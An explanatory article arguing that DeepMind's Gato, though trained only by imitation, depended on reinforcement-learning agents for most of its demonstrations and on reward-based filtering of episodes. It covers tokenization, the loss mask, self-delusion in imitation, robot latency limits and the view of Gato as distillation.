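# DeepMind's Gato as evidence that broad competence can come from imitation without reinforcement learning

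## Two ways to train an agent, and what was in dispute in 2022

Gato is a neural network that DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory in London, published in May 2022. With a single set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), it plays Atari games, captions images, chats, moves simulated bodies and stacks blocks with a real robot arm. Both this range and the training method were unusual at the time. Most of the famous AI agents before Gato had learned by trial and error, with a reward for doing well. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, trained Gato "in a purely supervised manner". It learned to predict the next item in large stores of text, captions and recordings of other agents at work, and never tried out an action during training to see whether it led to a reward.

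Some readers concluded that imitation alone could produce broadly competent agents, and that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method, had been unnecessary. Judging that conclusion requires distinguishing which kinds of training use reward, and where they use it. The differences are easiest to see on one old arcade game.

### The same game, learned in different ways

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle to knock a ball into a wall of bricks, and each brick hit adds to the score. A program playing it receives the screen (the *observation*), chooses a joystick move (the *action*) and receives the next screen. The program's *policy*, which below is always a neural network, is the rule that maps its observations so far to its next action. The *reward* is a number that the program receives after each action, in Atari usually the change in the score. An *episode* is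 one complete game, recorded as observations, actions and sometimes rewards. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode.

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) changes the policy to increase its expected return. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a deep Q-network (DQN) on seven Atari games, including Breakout. The network used the last four frames to estimate how much reward would follow each available move. At the start of training it played only random moves, but after a million frames it played one move in ten at random and otherwise chose the move with the highest estimate. The algorithm sampled moves from a memory of past play and adjusted their estimates toward the reward received plus the network's highest estimate for the next screen. It learned without examples of good play. Although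 feedback on a move could take thousands of steps to arrive, the method beat all earlier approaches on six of the seven games and a human expert on three.

Now suppose we have recordings of all the games a DQN agent played, including the hopeless early ones. A second network has to learn from these recordings without being able to play the games itself.

The crudest option is *behaviour cloning*, which ignores the score and trains a new network to predict the recorded move from the recorded screen. Training minimises −Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ), where oₜ is what the player had seen by step t, aₜ is the move it made, and π is the probability that the new network gives to that move. This is the simplest form of *imitation learning*, the family of methods that reproduce recorded behaviour instead of maximising reward. The person or program whose play was recorded is the *demonstrator*. The clone learns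 the demonstrator's mistakes along with its good shots, and adds some of its own. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) shows that if the clone errs at a rate ε on screens like those in the recordings, its errors over a game of H steps can grow as H²ε rather than Hε. One mistake can send the ball somewhere it never went in the recordings, leaving the clone with no example to follow for the moves after it.

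*Filtered behaviour cloning* discards the low-scoring games and trains on the rest in the same way as ordinary behaviour cloning. Reward still affects the result because it determines which games are kept, even though the network never receives it.

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains on all the recordings and, like other RL, seeks the policy with the highest return, but without any new play. To beat the recordings, the policy must depart from them, which means answering what Levine and colleagues call "what if" questions, such as how a game would have gone had the paddle moved left at a given moment. If no recorded player ever moved left there, the answer is a guess, and a method that picks the actions with the highest estimated returns will tend to pick ones it has overestimated. Offline methods therefore usually include some safeguard against overestimation. Conservative Q-learning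 (CQL), a leading method around 2021, makes its estimates deliberately pessimistic.

If the trained DQN network is still available, a richer option is *distillation*, which trains a new network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of an old one (the teacher). Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues did this at DeepMind in *Policy Distillation* (2015), seven years before Gato. Their Breakout teacher scored 303.9 points. A student that learned only the teacher's top-ranked move scored 235.9, while one that learned the teacher's full spread of preferences over moves scored 287.8. They also distilled ten single-game teachers into one network, which kept 89.3% of the teachers' performance on average, but only 71.1% on Breakout. Each game still had its own output layer, selected by a label, so the network did not have to identify the game.

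When Rusu and colleagues sought the same breadth directly, by training a single DQN on many games from reward, it generally did worse than the single-game networks. They suspected interference between the policies, mismatched reward scales and the instability of the method. Combining trained networks by supervised learning was therefore easier than training one network on many games from reward. This is early evidence for Gato's recipe, though slightly weakened because all ten teachers had learned from reward.

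### Control as a prediction problem

In 2021 two groups with roots at Berkeley began treating recorded episodes much as language models treat text. A language model is typically a *transformer*, a kind of neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (small units such as word pieces) and predicts the next one. The tokens don't have to be words.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, wrote each recorded game out as a sequence:

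R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

Here s is the screen, a is the move, and R is the *return-to-go*, the points scored from that step to the end of the game. The network learned to predict each move from everything before it. This is still imitation, with the same sort of loss as behaviour cloning, but each move is labelled with how well the game went afterwards. At play time the user sets the first R to a high score, and the network produces the kind of move that tended to precede high scores. After each brick, the program lowers the target by the points won. The general name for this method is *return-conditioned imitation*. It uses the return as an input to the network and does not train the network to increase it.

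Chen and colleagues compared the methods on the same 500,000 recorded steps, out of the 50 million a DQN agent took while learning. A score of 0 is equivalent to random play and 100 to a professional gamer. The CQL figures come from the CQL paper.

| Method | Breakout | Q*bert | Pong | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 267.5 | 15.4 | 106.1 | 2.5 |
| Offline RL (CQL) | 211.1 | 104.2 | 111.9 | 1.7 |
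| Behaviour cloning, all data | 138.9 | 17.3 | 85.2 | 2.1 |
| Behaviour cloning, best 10% | 28.5 | 6.6 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

The Breakout score somewhat overstates Decision Transformer's advantage. It comes from three training runs with a spread of 97.5 points either way, and offline RL scored far higher on Q*bert. Filtering did badly on every game, probably because a tenth of a small dataset is very little to learn from. On a set of simulated-body tasks with more data, cloning the best tenth did about as well as Decision Transformer, averaging 56.7 against 56.1. Choosing which episodes to imitate can account for nearly all of an agent's success. Chen and colleagues showed this in a small puzzle where the agent must pick up a key long before it reaches a door, using 10,000 episodes of purely random moves as training data. Plain cloning succeeded 1.6% of the time, and cloning only the successful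 episodes succeeded 95.1% of the time.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "trajectory stitching" as the central limitation of return-conditioning. One recorded game may have a strong opening and a poor finish, and another the reverse. Offline RL can in principle join the two good halves, but a network that has only learned which moves went with which totals has no obvious way to do so.

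The other 2021 system, Trajectory Transformer, learned to predict every number in an episode, so it can forecast what will happen as well as what the demonstrator would do. Janner, Li and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, turned each number into a token. A simulated body with N sensor readings and M joints gives N + M + 1 tokens per step, the last one being the reward. To choose an action, the program runs a beam search, which extends several candidate futures token by token and keeps only the best few. Whether the system is an imitator or a reward-maximiser depends on how the search ranks these futures. The same weights produce imitation if it keeps the most probable ones, and reward-seeking behaviour if it keeps those with the highest predicted reward.

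Reed and colleagues name these two systems as Gato's closest relatives. The earlier systems reused one design across tasks but learned new weights for each, so a Decision Transformer trained on Breakout is no use at Pong. Gato uses one set of weights for all 604 of its tasks. It also has no return in its input by default. Instead of asking for a high score, the user supplies part of a successful demonstration, which the network continues. Reed and colleagues did condition on the return in one experiment, where they trained Gato further on the robot arm. They call their approach behaviour cloning, though *filtered* behaviour cloning is more exact, since they found it effective to remove the weaker episodes before training.

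### Prediction, reward, or one after the other

By 2022 each approach had a strong record but also a gap in it. RL had produced the famous game-playing agents, but they were mostly narrow. DQN used the same training method for every game, yet a network trained for one game "could not play another game well", as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) puts it. Some later RL agents did handle many tasks with one network, though usually within a single family such as Atari. Reward still had supporters at DeepMind. In 2021 researchers there had argued in "Reward is enough" that maximising reward could give rise to intelligence in general, and the company's XLand project was training agents by RL across a vast range of generated games.

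Training by prediction had already produced broad competence in language. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters that learned to predict the next token of a very large body of text. This first, broad phase of training is called *pretraining*. It had usually been followed by *fine-tuning*, further training on a smaller dataset for one task, which typically took thousands of examples or more. GPT-3 could often skip fine-tuning. Given an instruction or a few examples in its input, it translated, answered questions and added three-digit numbers with its weights unchanged, an ability called *in-context learning*. For Breakout, the older method would mean pretraining a network on recordings of fifty other games and then fine-tuning it on a small set of recorded Breakout games. The network could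 also be fine-tuned by letting it play Breakout for points, but that would be RL.

GPT-3 learned a wide range of tasks without any reward, but it only wrote text and did not control anything. Brown and colleagues, who built it, wrote that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits", and suggested fine-tuning with reinforcement learning as one remedy. They added that useful language systems might be better thought of as taking goal-directed actions than as making predictions.

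So it was not yet clear how to train a broadly competent agent. Prediction might be enough, given recordings of enough behaviour, or reward might be needed from the start. A third possibility, roughly the one Brown and colleagues had in mind, was that prediction would give the agent breadth and reward would then improve its performance. Gato was the first large test of prediction alone in a model that took real actions, though Reed and colleagues were not arguing for that approach. They chose supervised training "for simplicity" and saw no reason in principle against training the same network with RL.

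### Tools that answer and agents that act

People outside machine learning also followed the question because of an older argument about what advanced AI would be like. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group later renamed MIRI. He defined a tool AI as one that calculates which action would maximise some quantity and summarises the result for a user, and an agent AI as one that makes the same calculation and executes the action (the forum post *Tools versus agents* reproduces both definitions). His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person can and, as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* relates, has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise. Karnofsky thought a tool "ought to be our default picture" of artificial general intelligence, according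 to *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the institute replied that it was not obvious AI would or should develop that way.

The essayist Gwern went further in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that systems that only compute will lose out to systems that act and learn from their actions, since "all problems are reinforcement-learning problems". By contrast, Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objected to the habit of modelling advanced AI as a single rational agent with a utility function, and proposed a model based on AI services instead.

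This dispute mapped naturally onto training methods, because a network that has only learned to predict looks like a tool, while one that has learned to seek reward looks like an agent. If broad competence required training on reward, anyone who wanted it would also have to build an agent and accept whatever dangers come with a system that pursues a score. They might be able to avoid this if prediction were enough.

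Gato is hard to classify. It learned by prediction, yet it moves a robot arm with no person approving each step. It also does not match Karnofsky's description of an agent, because it outputs what the demonstrator would probably have done, without first calculating which action would maximise anything. It is an agent in the limited sense that its outputs change what it observes next. It is much harder to say whether it is an agent in the sense that worried people, a system that selects actions for their results.

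Readers drew two claims from Gato, either of which could be true without the other. The first was that agents would emerge from pretraining alone, with no reward-driven training afterwards. The second was that reward-driven training was not the path to broad competence.

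## How Gato turns hundreds of tasks into next-token prediction

Both claims rest on the same design choice. Gato treats captioning a photograph, pressing a button in an Atari game and moving a robot arm's joints as the same task, which is to predict the next token in a sequence. Gato's builders therefore had to represent camera images and motor commands as tokens, and decide which of those tokens the network should learn to predict.

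### From sensor readings to tokens

Reed and colleagues used a different rule for each kind of data.

| Data | Conversion | Token numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Text | split into subwords from a vocabulary of 32,000 | 0 to 31,999 |
| Discrete values, such as Atari buttons | used as they are | 0 to 1,023 |
| Continuous values, such as joint angles | squashed, then sorted into 1,024 bins | 32,000 to 33,023 |
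| Images | cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels | none |

Continuous values take the most work, because one sensor may give readings around 0.01 and another around 100. The tokenizer passes each reading x through a *mu-law* function, a formula that comes from audio compression:

F(x) = sgn(x) · log(100·|x| + 1) / log(100·256 + 1)

The formula maps readings between −256 and 256 to the range from −1 to 1, and the tokenizer clips anything larger. For a joint reading of 0.5, the formula gives log 51 / log 25,601, or about 0.387. The tokenizer divides the range from −1 to 1 into 1,024 equal bins, and 0.387 lands in bin 710, since (0.387 + 1)/2 × 1,024 ≈ 710.3. It then adds 32,000 to avoid overlap with the text tokens, which gives token 32,710.

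The conversion loses some precision. Token 32710, for example, stands for any reading from about 0.497 to 0.507. Bins are about 0.0002 wide near zero and about 2 wide around 100, so the conversion preserves small movements best. Motor commands skip the mu-law step because they already lie between −1 and 1 in all of Gato's environments. A command of 0.5 therefore falls in bin 768 and becomes token 32768, whereas a reading of 0.5 becomes token 32710.

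A small convolutional network turns each image patch directly into a vector of 2,048 numbers, without first assigning it a token number, and adds information about the patch's row and column. All other tokens get their vectors from a learned lookup table. Atari buttons share their token numbers with the first 1,024 text subwords, so the model has to use the surrounding tokens to tell them apart.

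Within each timestep the observation comes first, then a separator token, then the action. For the real robot arm, which has two cameras of 128 by 128 pixels, one timestep looks like this:

[64 patches, camera 1] [64 patches, camera 2] [about 22 joint and gripper readings] [separator] [5 motor commands]

Each timestep takes up about 156 tokens, calculated from a dataset of 980 million tokens in 15,700 episodes of 400 timesteps each. An episode strings its timesteps together in order, so 20 seconds of stacking becomes over 62,000 tokens.

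### What the network learns to predict

Gato's loss is the behaviour-cloning loss from the Breakout example, applied to tokens and with one extra factor:

L = −Σ m(l) · log p(s_l | s_1, …, s_(l−1))

The sum runs over all positions l in all the sequences of a training batch. The *mask* m(l) is 1 if the token s_l is text or part of a recorded action, and 0 otherwise. Training with this loss is ordinary language modelling on text and behaviour cloning on recorded episodes. In a robot timestep, only the 5 command tokens out of 156 count towards the loss, and the other 151 serve only as input.

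Image patches almost have to be masked from the loss, because a patch has no token number that could serve as the right answer. Joint readings do have one, so Reed and colleagues could have included them, but they left predicting observations to future work. Gato therefore learns to predict what the demonstrator would do next, but not what the cameras will show next. Unlike Trajectory Transformer, it has no forecasts to search through, so its control skills have to come from imitation.

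Later systems suggest that the mask reduced Gato's performance somewhat. In *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*, Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024) built JAT, an open model along Gato's lines, and found that making it predict observations as well produced a better agent. In *RoboCat*, DeepMind's own successor for robot arms, Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues (2023) kept Gato's architecture but used an image encoder that describes each picture with 64 tokens from a fixed codebook, which gave the network definite targets to predict. Performance improved when they also trained it to predict the image five timesteps ahead, an interval they chose because pictures one step apart can look nearly identical. *A Generalist Dynamics Model for Control* (2023) goes furthest, fitting the Gato architecture to every token of an episode, including observations and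 rewards, so the network models the environment as well as the actor. All three still train by prediction, so their results are evidence against Gato's particular loss but not against the general idea of learning without reward.

### The network and four days of training

Gato is a transformer with 24 layers and about 1.2 billion parameters. Each token enters as a vector of 2,048 numbers. In every layer, an *attention* step lets each position use information from the positions before it, and a second step processes each position separately. After the last layer, the network gives a probability for each possible next token. None of this is specific to robots or games. Reed and colleagues say they chose a transformer because it is simple and scales well.

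Gato trained for a million steps, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 520 billion tokens. Roughly 85% of them came from recorded control episodes and the rest from text and captioned images. Based on the published sampling weights, training went through the main set of Atari recordings about forty times but used only about 2% of the largest dataset, which holds episodes of simulated bodies with heavily randomised physics.

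Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a common rule that training a transformer takes six operations per parameter per token, which comes to about 4 × 10²¹ operations for Gato. The hardware figures are consistent with this estimate. Reed and colleagues used 256 of Google's TPU v3 chips for about four days, and Google Cloud's *TPU v3* lists a peak of 123 trillion operations per second for each chip. At full speed the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10²² operations, so the run achieved about a third of the peak, within the 30% to 50% that Epoch AI gives as typical for large runs.

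Training Gato was cheap even by 2022 standards. Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies AI compute, estimated that the run would cost about $49,000 at Google's public rates, compared with more than $11 million for PaLM, a language model Google had published a month earlier. GPT-3 had taken about eighty times as much compute as Gato. But the $49,000 excludes the cost of producing the recordings, and most of the control recordings came from agents that Reed and colleagues had first trained with RL.

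### Why Gato needs a demonstration

Gato's input does not include the name of the task. An Atari screen usually shows which game is being played, but many of the 604 tasks share the same body, kind of observation and controls. The user therefore starts Gato with a *prompt*, by default part of a successful demonstration of the task.

Reed and colleagues prepared the network for this by adding a segment of another episode to the start of a quarter of the training sequences. The added segment came from the same demonstrator on the same task. Half of these segments were from the end of the episode, where the finished result is often visible and can show the goal. The other half were from random points in the episode.

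Without a prompt, a network that starts off undecided between tasks can settle on one by treating its own earlier actions as evidence of which task it has been given. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind analysed this problem, which they called *self-delusion*, in *Shaking the foundations* (2021), seven months before Gato appeared. Scott Reed, who led the Gato project, was a co-author.

Suppose half the recordings in a dataset show an arm stacking a red block on a blue block, and half show it stacking the blue block on a green block. The starting scenes look alike. The demonstrator knew which job it had, and at each early step it moved towards the red block 90% of the time on the first job and 10% of the time on the second. A network trained on these recordings correctly learns that the first move goes towards red half the time, and that a move towards red makes the red-on-blue job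 90% likely.

Now the network controls the arm without a prompt, and the user wants blue on green. The network samples a first move, which by chance is towards red. That move joins the input, where it looks exactly like a demonstrator's move, so the network's predictions now imply a 90% chance that the job is red on blue. The next move will go towards red with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If it does, the implied chance of red on blue rises to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or almost 99%. The network is then almost committed to the wrong job, though it has received no outside information about the task. This will happen in half of all runs, and the arm may still stack the wrong blocks competently.

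The network's error is to treat its own move as evidence about the job. A demonstrator's move is evidence because the demonstrator knew the job and acted on that knowledge, whereas the network's move came from a random draw. In causal notation, the network computes P(job | a) when it should compute P(job | do(a)), where do(a) marks an action the system selected itself. P(job | do(a)) stays at one half, and only what happens after the move can change it.

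Ortega and colleagues showed the difference on a simulated row of five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model imitated an expert who knew the best machine and played it 60% of the time. The researchers reported three runs of twenty plays for each method. When the model treated its own past plays as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. When it learned only from the payouts, all three runs ended mostly on the right machine. These six runs are only an illustration, but the mathematics does not depend on them.

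A prompt helps because its moves come from a demonstrator who knew the task. Two demonstrated moves towards the blue block would bring the implied probability that the task is to put blue on green to almost 99% before Gato had moved. Rich observations help too, and Ortega and colleagues expected self-delusion to matter little where the observations reveal the task. Breakout is one such case because its screen looks like no other game's.

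The problem affects how far imitation can go without interaction. Ortega and colleagues argue that more recordings will not solve it in general, because none of them contain the demonstrator's hidden knowledge. In their remedy, *counterfactual teaching*, an expert shows during training what it would have done after each of the learner's moves. Reed and colleagues mention this method but did not try it.

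Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024). Their example is a trader who can tell which way a stock will move and so always profits. A model that sees only the trades learns that every trade makes money, and still predicts a profit when it buys or sells at random. Similarly, a language model that guesses who wrote a research paper may then treat the guess as a fact it has read. Douglas and colleagues proved that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their results removes this delusion, and they confirmed the effect with small Decision Transformers on simple games. Gato's training did not include this kind of retraining, which conditions on whether the actions earned a reward and so is not pure imitation of others.

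### One step of control

In the simulated version of the block-stacking task, time stops while the network computes. The program first tokenizes the demonstration and uses its first 1,024 tokens as the prompt. The simulator then supplies two camera images and a set of joint readings, which the program converts to tokens and appends to the prompt, followed by the separator.

The network now gives a probability for every possible value of the first motor command. The program samples one value, appends its token and runs the network again for the second command, repeating this until it has all five. It then reverses the tokenization, so that token 32768 becomes a command of about 0.5, and sends the commands to the simulated arm. The arm moves for a twentieth of a second, the simulator returns new images, and the cycle repeats.

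At 156 tokens per timestep, the 1,024-token window holds six full timesteps and part of a seventh, or about a third of a second. The default prompt therefore shows only the very start of a 20-second demonstration. Each new timestep pushes older tokens out of the window, so the prompt is gone after seven steps. When running Gato, but not in training, Reed and colleagues reduced this loss with a *Transformer-XL memory*, which keeps some of the network's intermediate results for tokens that have left the window.

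Other tasks need fewer tokens per step, but the average episode is still too long for the window in every control dataset. Procgen, a set of generated arcade games, has the shortest episodes on average, at about 2,800 tokens.

This probably explains why prompting helped less than the theory suggests it should. In preliminary experiments, Reed and colleagues found that differently built prompts gave very similar results, which they attributed to the short context window. In early tests on new environments, prompting did not significantly improve performance. Gato's window could not hold enough of a demonstration for it to learn in context as GPT-3 had, so they had to fine-tune it for new tasks.

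A longer window would have required much more computation, because attention compares every token with every earlier one, and doubling the length roughly quadruples that work. A model can also fit more timesteps into its window by using fewer tokens for each. JAT uses two vectors per timestep, one for the whole observation and one for the action. According to Gallouédec and colleagues, its window covers 19 times as many timesteps as Gato's on Atari and more than 25 times as many on Meta-World, a suite of simulated robot-arm tasks. RoboCat, by contrast, repeats a picture of the goal at every timestep, and its 1,024-token window holds only about three timesteps.

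### Twenty decisions a second

A real robot arm keeps moving while the network computes. The stacking robot needs a new command 20 times a second, so the network has 0.05 seconds for each decision. It ran on an Nvidia GeForce RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card. The procedure used in simulation was too slow to meet that time limit, so Reed and colleagues made two changes.

For the real robot, DeepMind cut Gato's context to a single timestep. Gato therefore acted only on the current camera images and joint readings, with no memory of the previous timestep and no room for a demonstration. It didn't need a prompt because every stacking episode in its pretraining data, simulated or real, had the same goal of putting the red object on the blue one.

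They also had the network produce all five commands in one pass instead of five. They blanked out the action tokens in the training input, so the network learned to predict each command without the others as input. One command can therefore no longer depend on another, so if two combinations would work equally well, the network may mix parts of both. Even with both changes, Gato exceeded its time limit by about 0.01 seconds per step.

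Reed and colleagues kept Gato at 1.2 billion parameters so that it could meet that deadline on the robot, although their tests of smaller versions indicated that a larger model would do better. A network that only played Atari and wrote captions could have been far bigger. Gato's weak results, including its clumsy conversation, are therefore poor evidence about what imitation can achieve at larger scale.

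The constraint has since loosened, but it still holds for models that run on the robot itself. *Vision-language-action models* are pretrained on images and text, then trained further to output robot actions. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) puts one of the smaller ones, π0, at 19 decisions a second on Jetson Thor, a computer built to be carried by robots, and finds that delay grows in proportion to model size. *TurboVLA* (2026) reports 32 decisions a second on an RTX 4090, the successor to Gato's card, with a model that needs less than a gigabyte of the card's memory.

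A robot can use a much larger model if the model doesn't have to run for every command. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, attached a small action network to a model of 552 billion parameters, more than 450 times Gato's size. The large model runs once for each *chunk* of upcoming commands, and the robot can carry out one chunk while the system prepares the next. Only a fraction of the parameters are active for any one token, and the second half of the model's layers never runs. On four H200 data-centre chips, a chunk took a median of 216 milliseconds in simulation and 384 on a real robot. Both times are several times longer than Gato's deadline and would be too slow if each chunk held a single command, but in one set of simulated tasks the robot carried out eight commands before it needed the next chunk.

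## Where reward enters Gato's training

Gato's own training run used no reinforcement learning (RL). But Gato learned by copying examples of games played and simulated bodies controlled well, and on most of the tasks an RL agent produced those examples.

### What produced the recordings

Reed and colleagues published the number of tasks in each control domain and each domain's share of the training sequences, and they described how they collected nearly all of the data. The table combines this information. The shares add up to about 85% because text and captioned images made up the rest.

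| Domain | Tasks | Share of training mix | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DM Lab (first-person 3D worlds) | 254 | 9.4% | one IMPALA agent |
| Control Suite (simulated bodies) | 110 | 17.8% | D4PG agents, or MPO agents where the input is images |
| Atari | 79 | 19.5% | Muesli agents |
| BabyAI (instructions in a grid world) | 46 | 9.1% | a hand-written program |
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | 45 | 9.0% | MPO |
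| Modular RL (walking bodies, some with limbs missing) | 38 | 8.2% | D4PG agents |
| Procgen (generated arcade games) | 16 | 5.3% | R2D2 agents |
| Manipulation Playground (simulated robot arm) | 4 | 1.7% | CRR, trained on human demonstrations |
| Block stacking, simulated and real | 2 | 2.7% | an agent trained in simulation for use on the real arm |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | 1 | 1.3% | a Muesli agent |
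| Playroom (simulated 3D room) | 1 | 1.3% | not described |

IMPALA, D4PG, MPO, Muesli and R2D2 are RL algorithms from DeepMind, and agents trained with them improve by acting and receiving reward. Critic-regularised regression (CRR) is a form of offline RL that imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those with a higher learned estimate of return. In the Manipulation Playground, people supplied the original behaviour, and reward then determined which parts of it the demonstrator kept.

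Every control domain except BabyAI and Playroom has a demonstrator known to have trained on reward. The domains with such a demonstrator contain 549 of the 596 control tasks, or 92%, and supply about three quarters of the whole training mix. Reed and colleagues do not describe the source of the Playroom recordings. Earlier DeepMind work in an environment of that name imitated recorded human play, so people may have produced these recordings too, but Playroom is only one task and hardly affects the totals.

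Gato was trained to predict every text token but only the action tokens of a control episode, so human writing shaped the network more than its small share of the training mix suggests. That influence does little to weaken the case that Gato learned its control skills from RL agents, because text contains no recorded actions to copy.

A single agent provided the demonstrations for all 254 DM Lab tasks, which make up more than two fifths of Gato's control tasks. Reed and colleagues trained this agent by RL on 18 generated tasks, then ran it on the full DM Lab set without further training. In DM Lab, therefore, Gato copied breadth that RL had already produced, which counts against using Gato to show that reward-driven training is the wrong path to broad competence. Gato's scores do not measure how good that agent was. They are expert-normalised, with a random policy at 0% and the demonstrator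 at 100%, so a high score shows only that Gato came close to its demonstrator.

In other domains, the agents that produced Gato's demonstrations needed a lot of reinforcement learning. Each of the 79 Atari environments had its own Muesli agent, trained for 200 million steps, for a total of 15.8 billion steps. For Modular RL, Reed and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of the 38 bodies and repeated this with 30 random seeds, for a total of 1,140 training runs.

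### Reward as a filter

Reward also determined which recordings Gato saw. Reed and colleagues recorded many of their agents while they were still learning, so the raw data included a lot of bad play. They then kept only episodes with a return of at least 80% of the *expert return*, which they defined as the best average that the demonstrator sustained over a run of consecutive episodes:

expert return = max over j of (R_j + R_(j+1) + … + R_(j+W−1)) / W, with W = min(1000, 0.1 × N)

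Here R_j is the total reward in episode j, N is the number of recorded episodes for the task, and W is the length of the run. Suppose a Breakout agent has 20,000 recorded games. A tenth of that is 2,000, so W takes its maximum value of 1,000. If the agent's best run of 1,000 games averaged 400 points, the cut-off is 320. Almost all the early games fall below it, along with some unlucky later ones. Averaging over a run prevents a single lucky game from setting the standard. If one game of 800 points had set it, the cut-off would have been 640, and hardly any games would have passed.

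The filter probably removed most of the Atari episodes. The agents' training yielded about 20,000 recorded episodes per game, but Gato's dataset has 63,400 episodes for the 51 main games, or about 1,240 per game.

Reed and colleagues give no scores for a Gato trained without the filter. The filter probably mattered less for Gato than for the clones in Chen and colleagues' key-and-door puzzle, because the puzzle's recordings came from random moves, whereas an RL agent late in its training plays well most of the time. Without the filter, though, Gato would also have learned from the agents' clumsy early play, and it could have reproduced either good or bad play because nothing in its input marked the good episodes.

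The other common remedy is to keep the weaker episodes and label them with their returns. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) applied this to Atari, training one network on recorded play from up to 46 games, and came close to human performance. The network scaled and performed better than the behaviour cloning, online RL and offline RL methods it was compared with. This result favours prediction over RL for training one network on many games, but it also suggests that some form of reward information is useful.

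Success measures came in at several other points:

- Robot-stacking episodes entered the dataset only if the robot succeeded.
- The default prompt is part of a successful demonstration.
- When Reed and colleagues fine-tuned Gato on tasks missing from its pretraining, they drew the demonstrations from the best 2,000 episodes.
- During fine-tuning they tested the network in the environment every 100 training steps, smoothed the scores over 50 runs, and reported the highest smoothed score. Reward therefore picked the version of the network that counted, which also biases the reported result slightly upwards.

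Each of these steps needs a way to tell good episodes from bad ones, even though none of them is reinforcement learning. Atari games provide a score, and in block stacking someone can check where the blocks ended up. A large collection of household videos comes with no such measure, so anyone applying Gato's training method to it would have to invent one or skip the filtering.

### Three meanings of "without reinforcement"

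Gato's loss contained no reward, which may be what people mean when they say that it learned "without reinforcement". The loss depends only on the probability Gato assigns to each recorded token, so clumsy and skilled actions in the dataset count equally. This holds even for the robot experiment in which Reed and colleagues conditioned Gato on the return.

The claim that Gato did without reward is false if it covers the whole process of building Gato. RL agents demonstrated 92% of the control tasks, and DeepMind used returns to choose which of their episodes Gato imitated. Without RL, DeepMind could have trained the same network on the same text and captions, but it would have lacked most of the control data.

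The strongest version of the claim is that broad competence does not require reward-trained demonstrators. Gato does not settle this. Testing it would require a second Gato with the same tasks and architecture but with demonstrators that had never been trained on reward, and Reed and colleagues did not build one.

BabyAI is the closest Gato comes to such a test. A program that solves each level using hand-written rules produced the demonstrations, 100,000 episodes per level. Gato reached more than 80% of the program's score on nearly all of the levels and 75% on BossLevel, the hardest. Behaviour cloning evidently works on this kind of demonstrator too, as the mathematics would suggest, because the loss depends on which action was recorded and not on how the demonstrator chose it.

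The open question is therefore where good demonstrations can come from, which depends on the domain. People have already written vast amounts of text, and they can also play Atari games or steer a robot arm by remote control. For one experiment, Reed and colleagues used a 3D mouse to collect 500 human demonstrations of a new stacking task, though the network they fine-tuned on them had already learned mostly from RL agents. Demonstrations are much harder to get for the simulated bodies in Modular RL, which can have arbitrary sets of limbs missing. People have no experience of walking in such bodies, and few could do it by setting the force at every joint many times a second. RL was a practical way to get those demonstrations, though a search program with access to the simulator might also have produced them.

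For most of Gato's control tasks, developers had to specify a reward and train a system to pursue it in order to produce the demonstrations. Human demonstrations can avoid that step, even though people also get good at games by practising and seeing what works. If that kind of learning counted as reward, no skilled behaviour would be reward-free, and the question would lose its point. For anyone building AI, it is more useful to ask whether the developer has to specify a reward and train a system on it.

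### Is Gato just a copy of its teachers?

Within a week of Gato's publication, the researcher Oliver Sourbut argued in *Gato's Generalisation* (2022) that it was best understood as distillation. Writing as a devil's advocate, Sourbut called Gato "no more general than the collection of experts" that produced its control data. Many of those experts had trained for more than 100 million steps each. The Atari experts had four times as much experience per game as the DQN that DeepMind published in *Nature*. Sourbut thought the Gato project might have produced a useful new way to compress many policies into one, and wished DeepMind had presented it that way.

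Reed and colleagues themselves use the word "distilled" when discussing networks trained on a single domain. One of these, trained only on Meta-World, succeeded 96.6% of the time across 50 tasks. Gato's training is a rough form of distillation, however, because Gato was trained only on the moves its teachers made, whereas the student in *Policy Distillation* could learn how strongly the teacher favored each possible move. Many of Gato's recordings also came from successive stages of a teacher's training, so it learned a blend of the better stages instead of one finished policy.

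Critics in the online debate that followed argued that the single network adds a training step but no new ability. They reasoned that developers must first train the RL agents that supply Gato's data, and still have those agents afterward. The developers could write a short program to select the right agent for each task. For a new task, they could take the agent from the most similar old task and train it further, using the computing time saved by not training Gato.

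Sourbut's size comparison supports part of this argument. The first DQN network had fewer than a million parameters. If each of Gato's 596 control tasks had its own network of one million parameters, together they would be about half the size of Gato. This comparison is rough, because Gato also handles text and images, and the newer agents that generated its training data may have been much larger than DQN. Sourbut asked for a direct comparison between Gato and those agents, in both parameters and computation per step, and guessed that Gato would mostly compare unfavorably.

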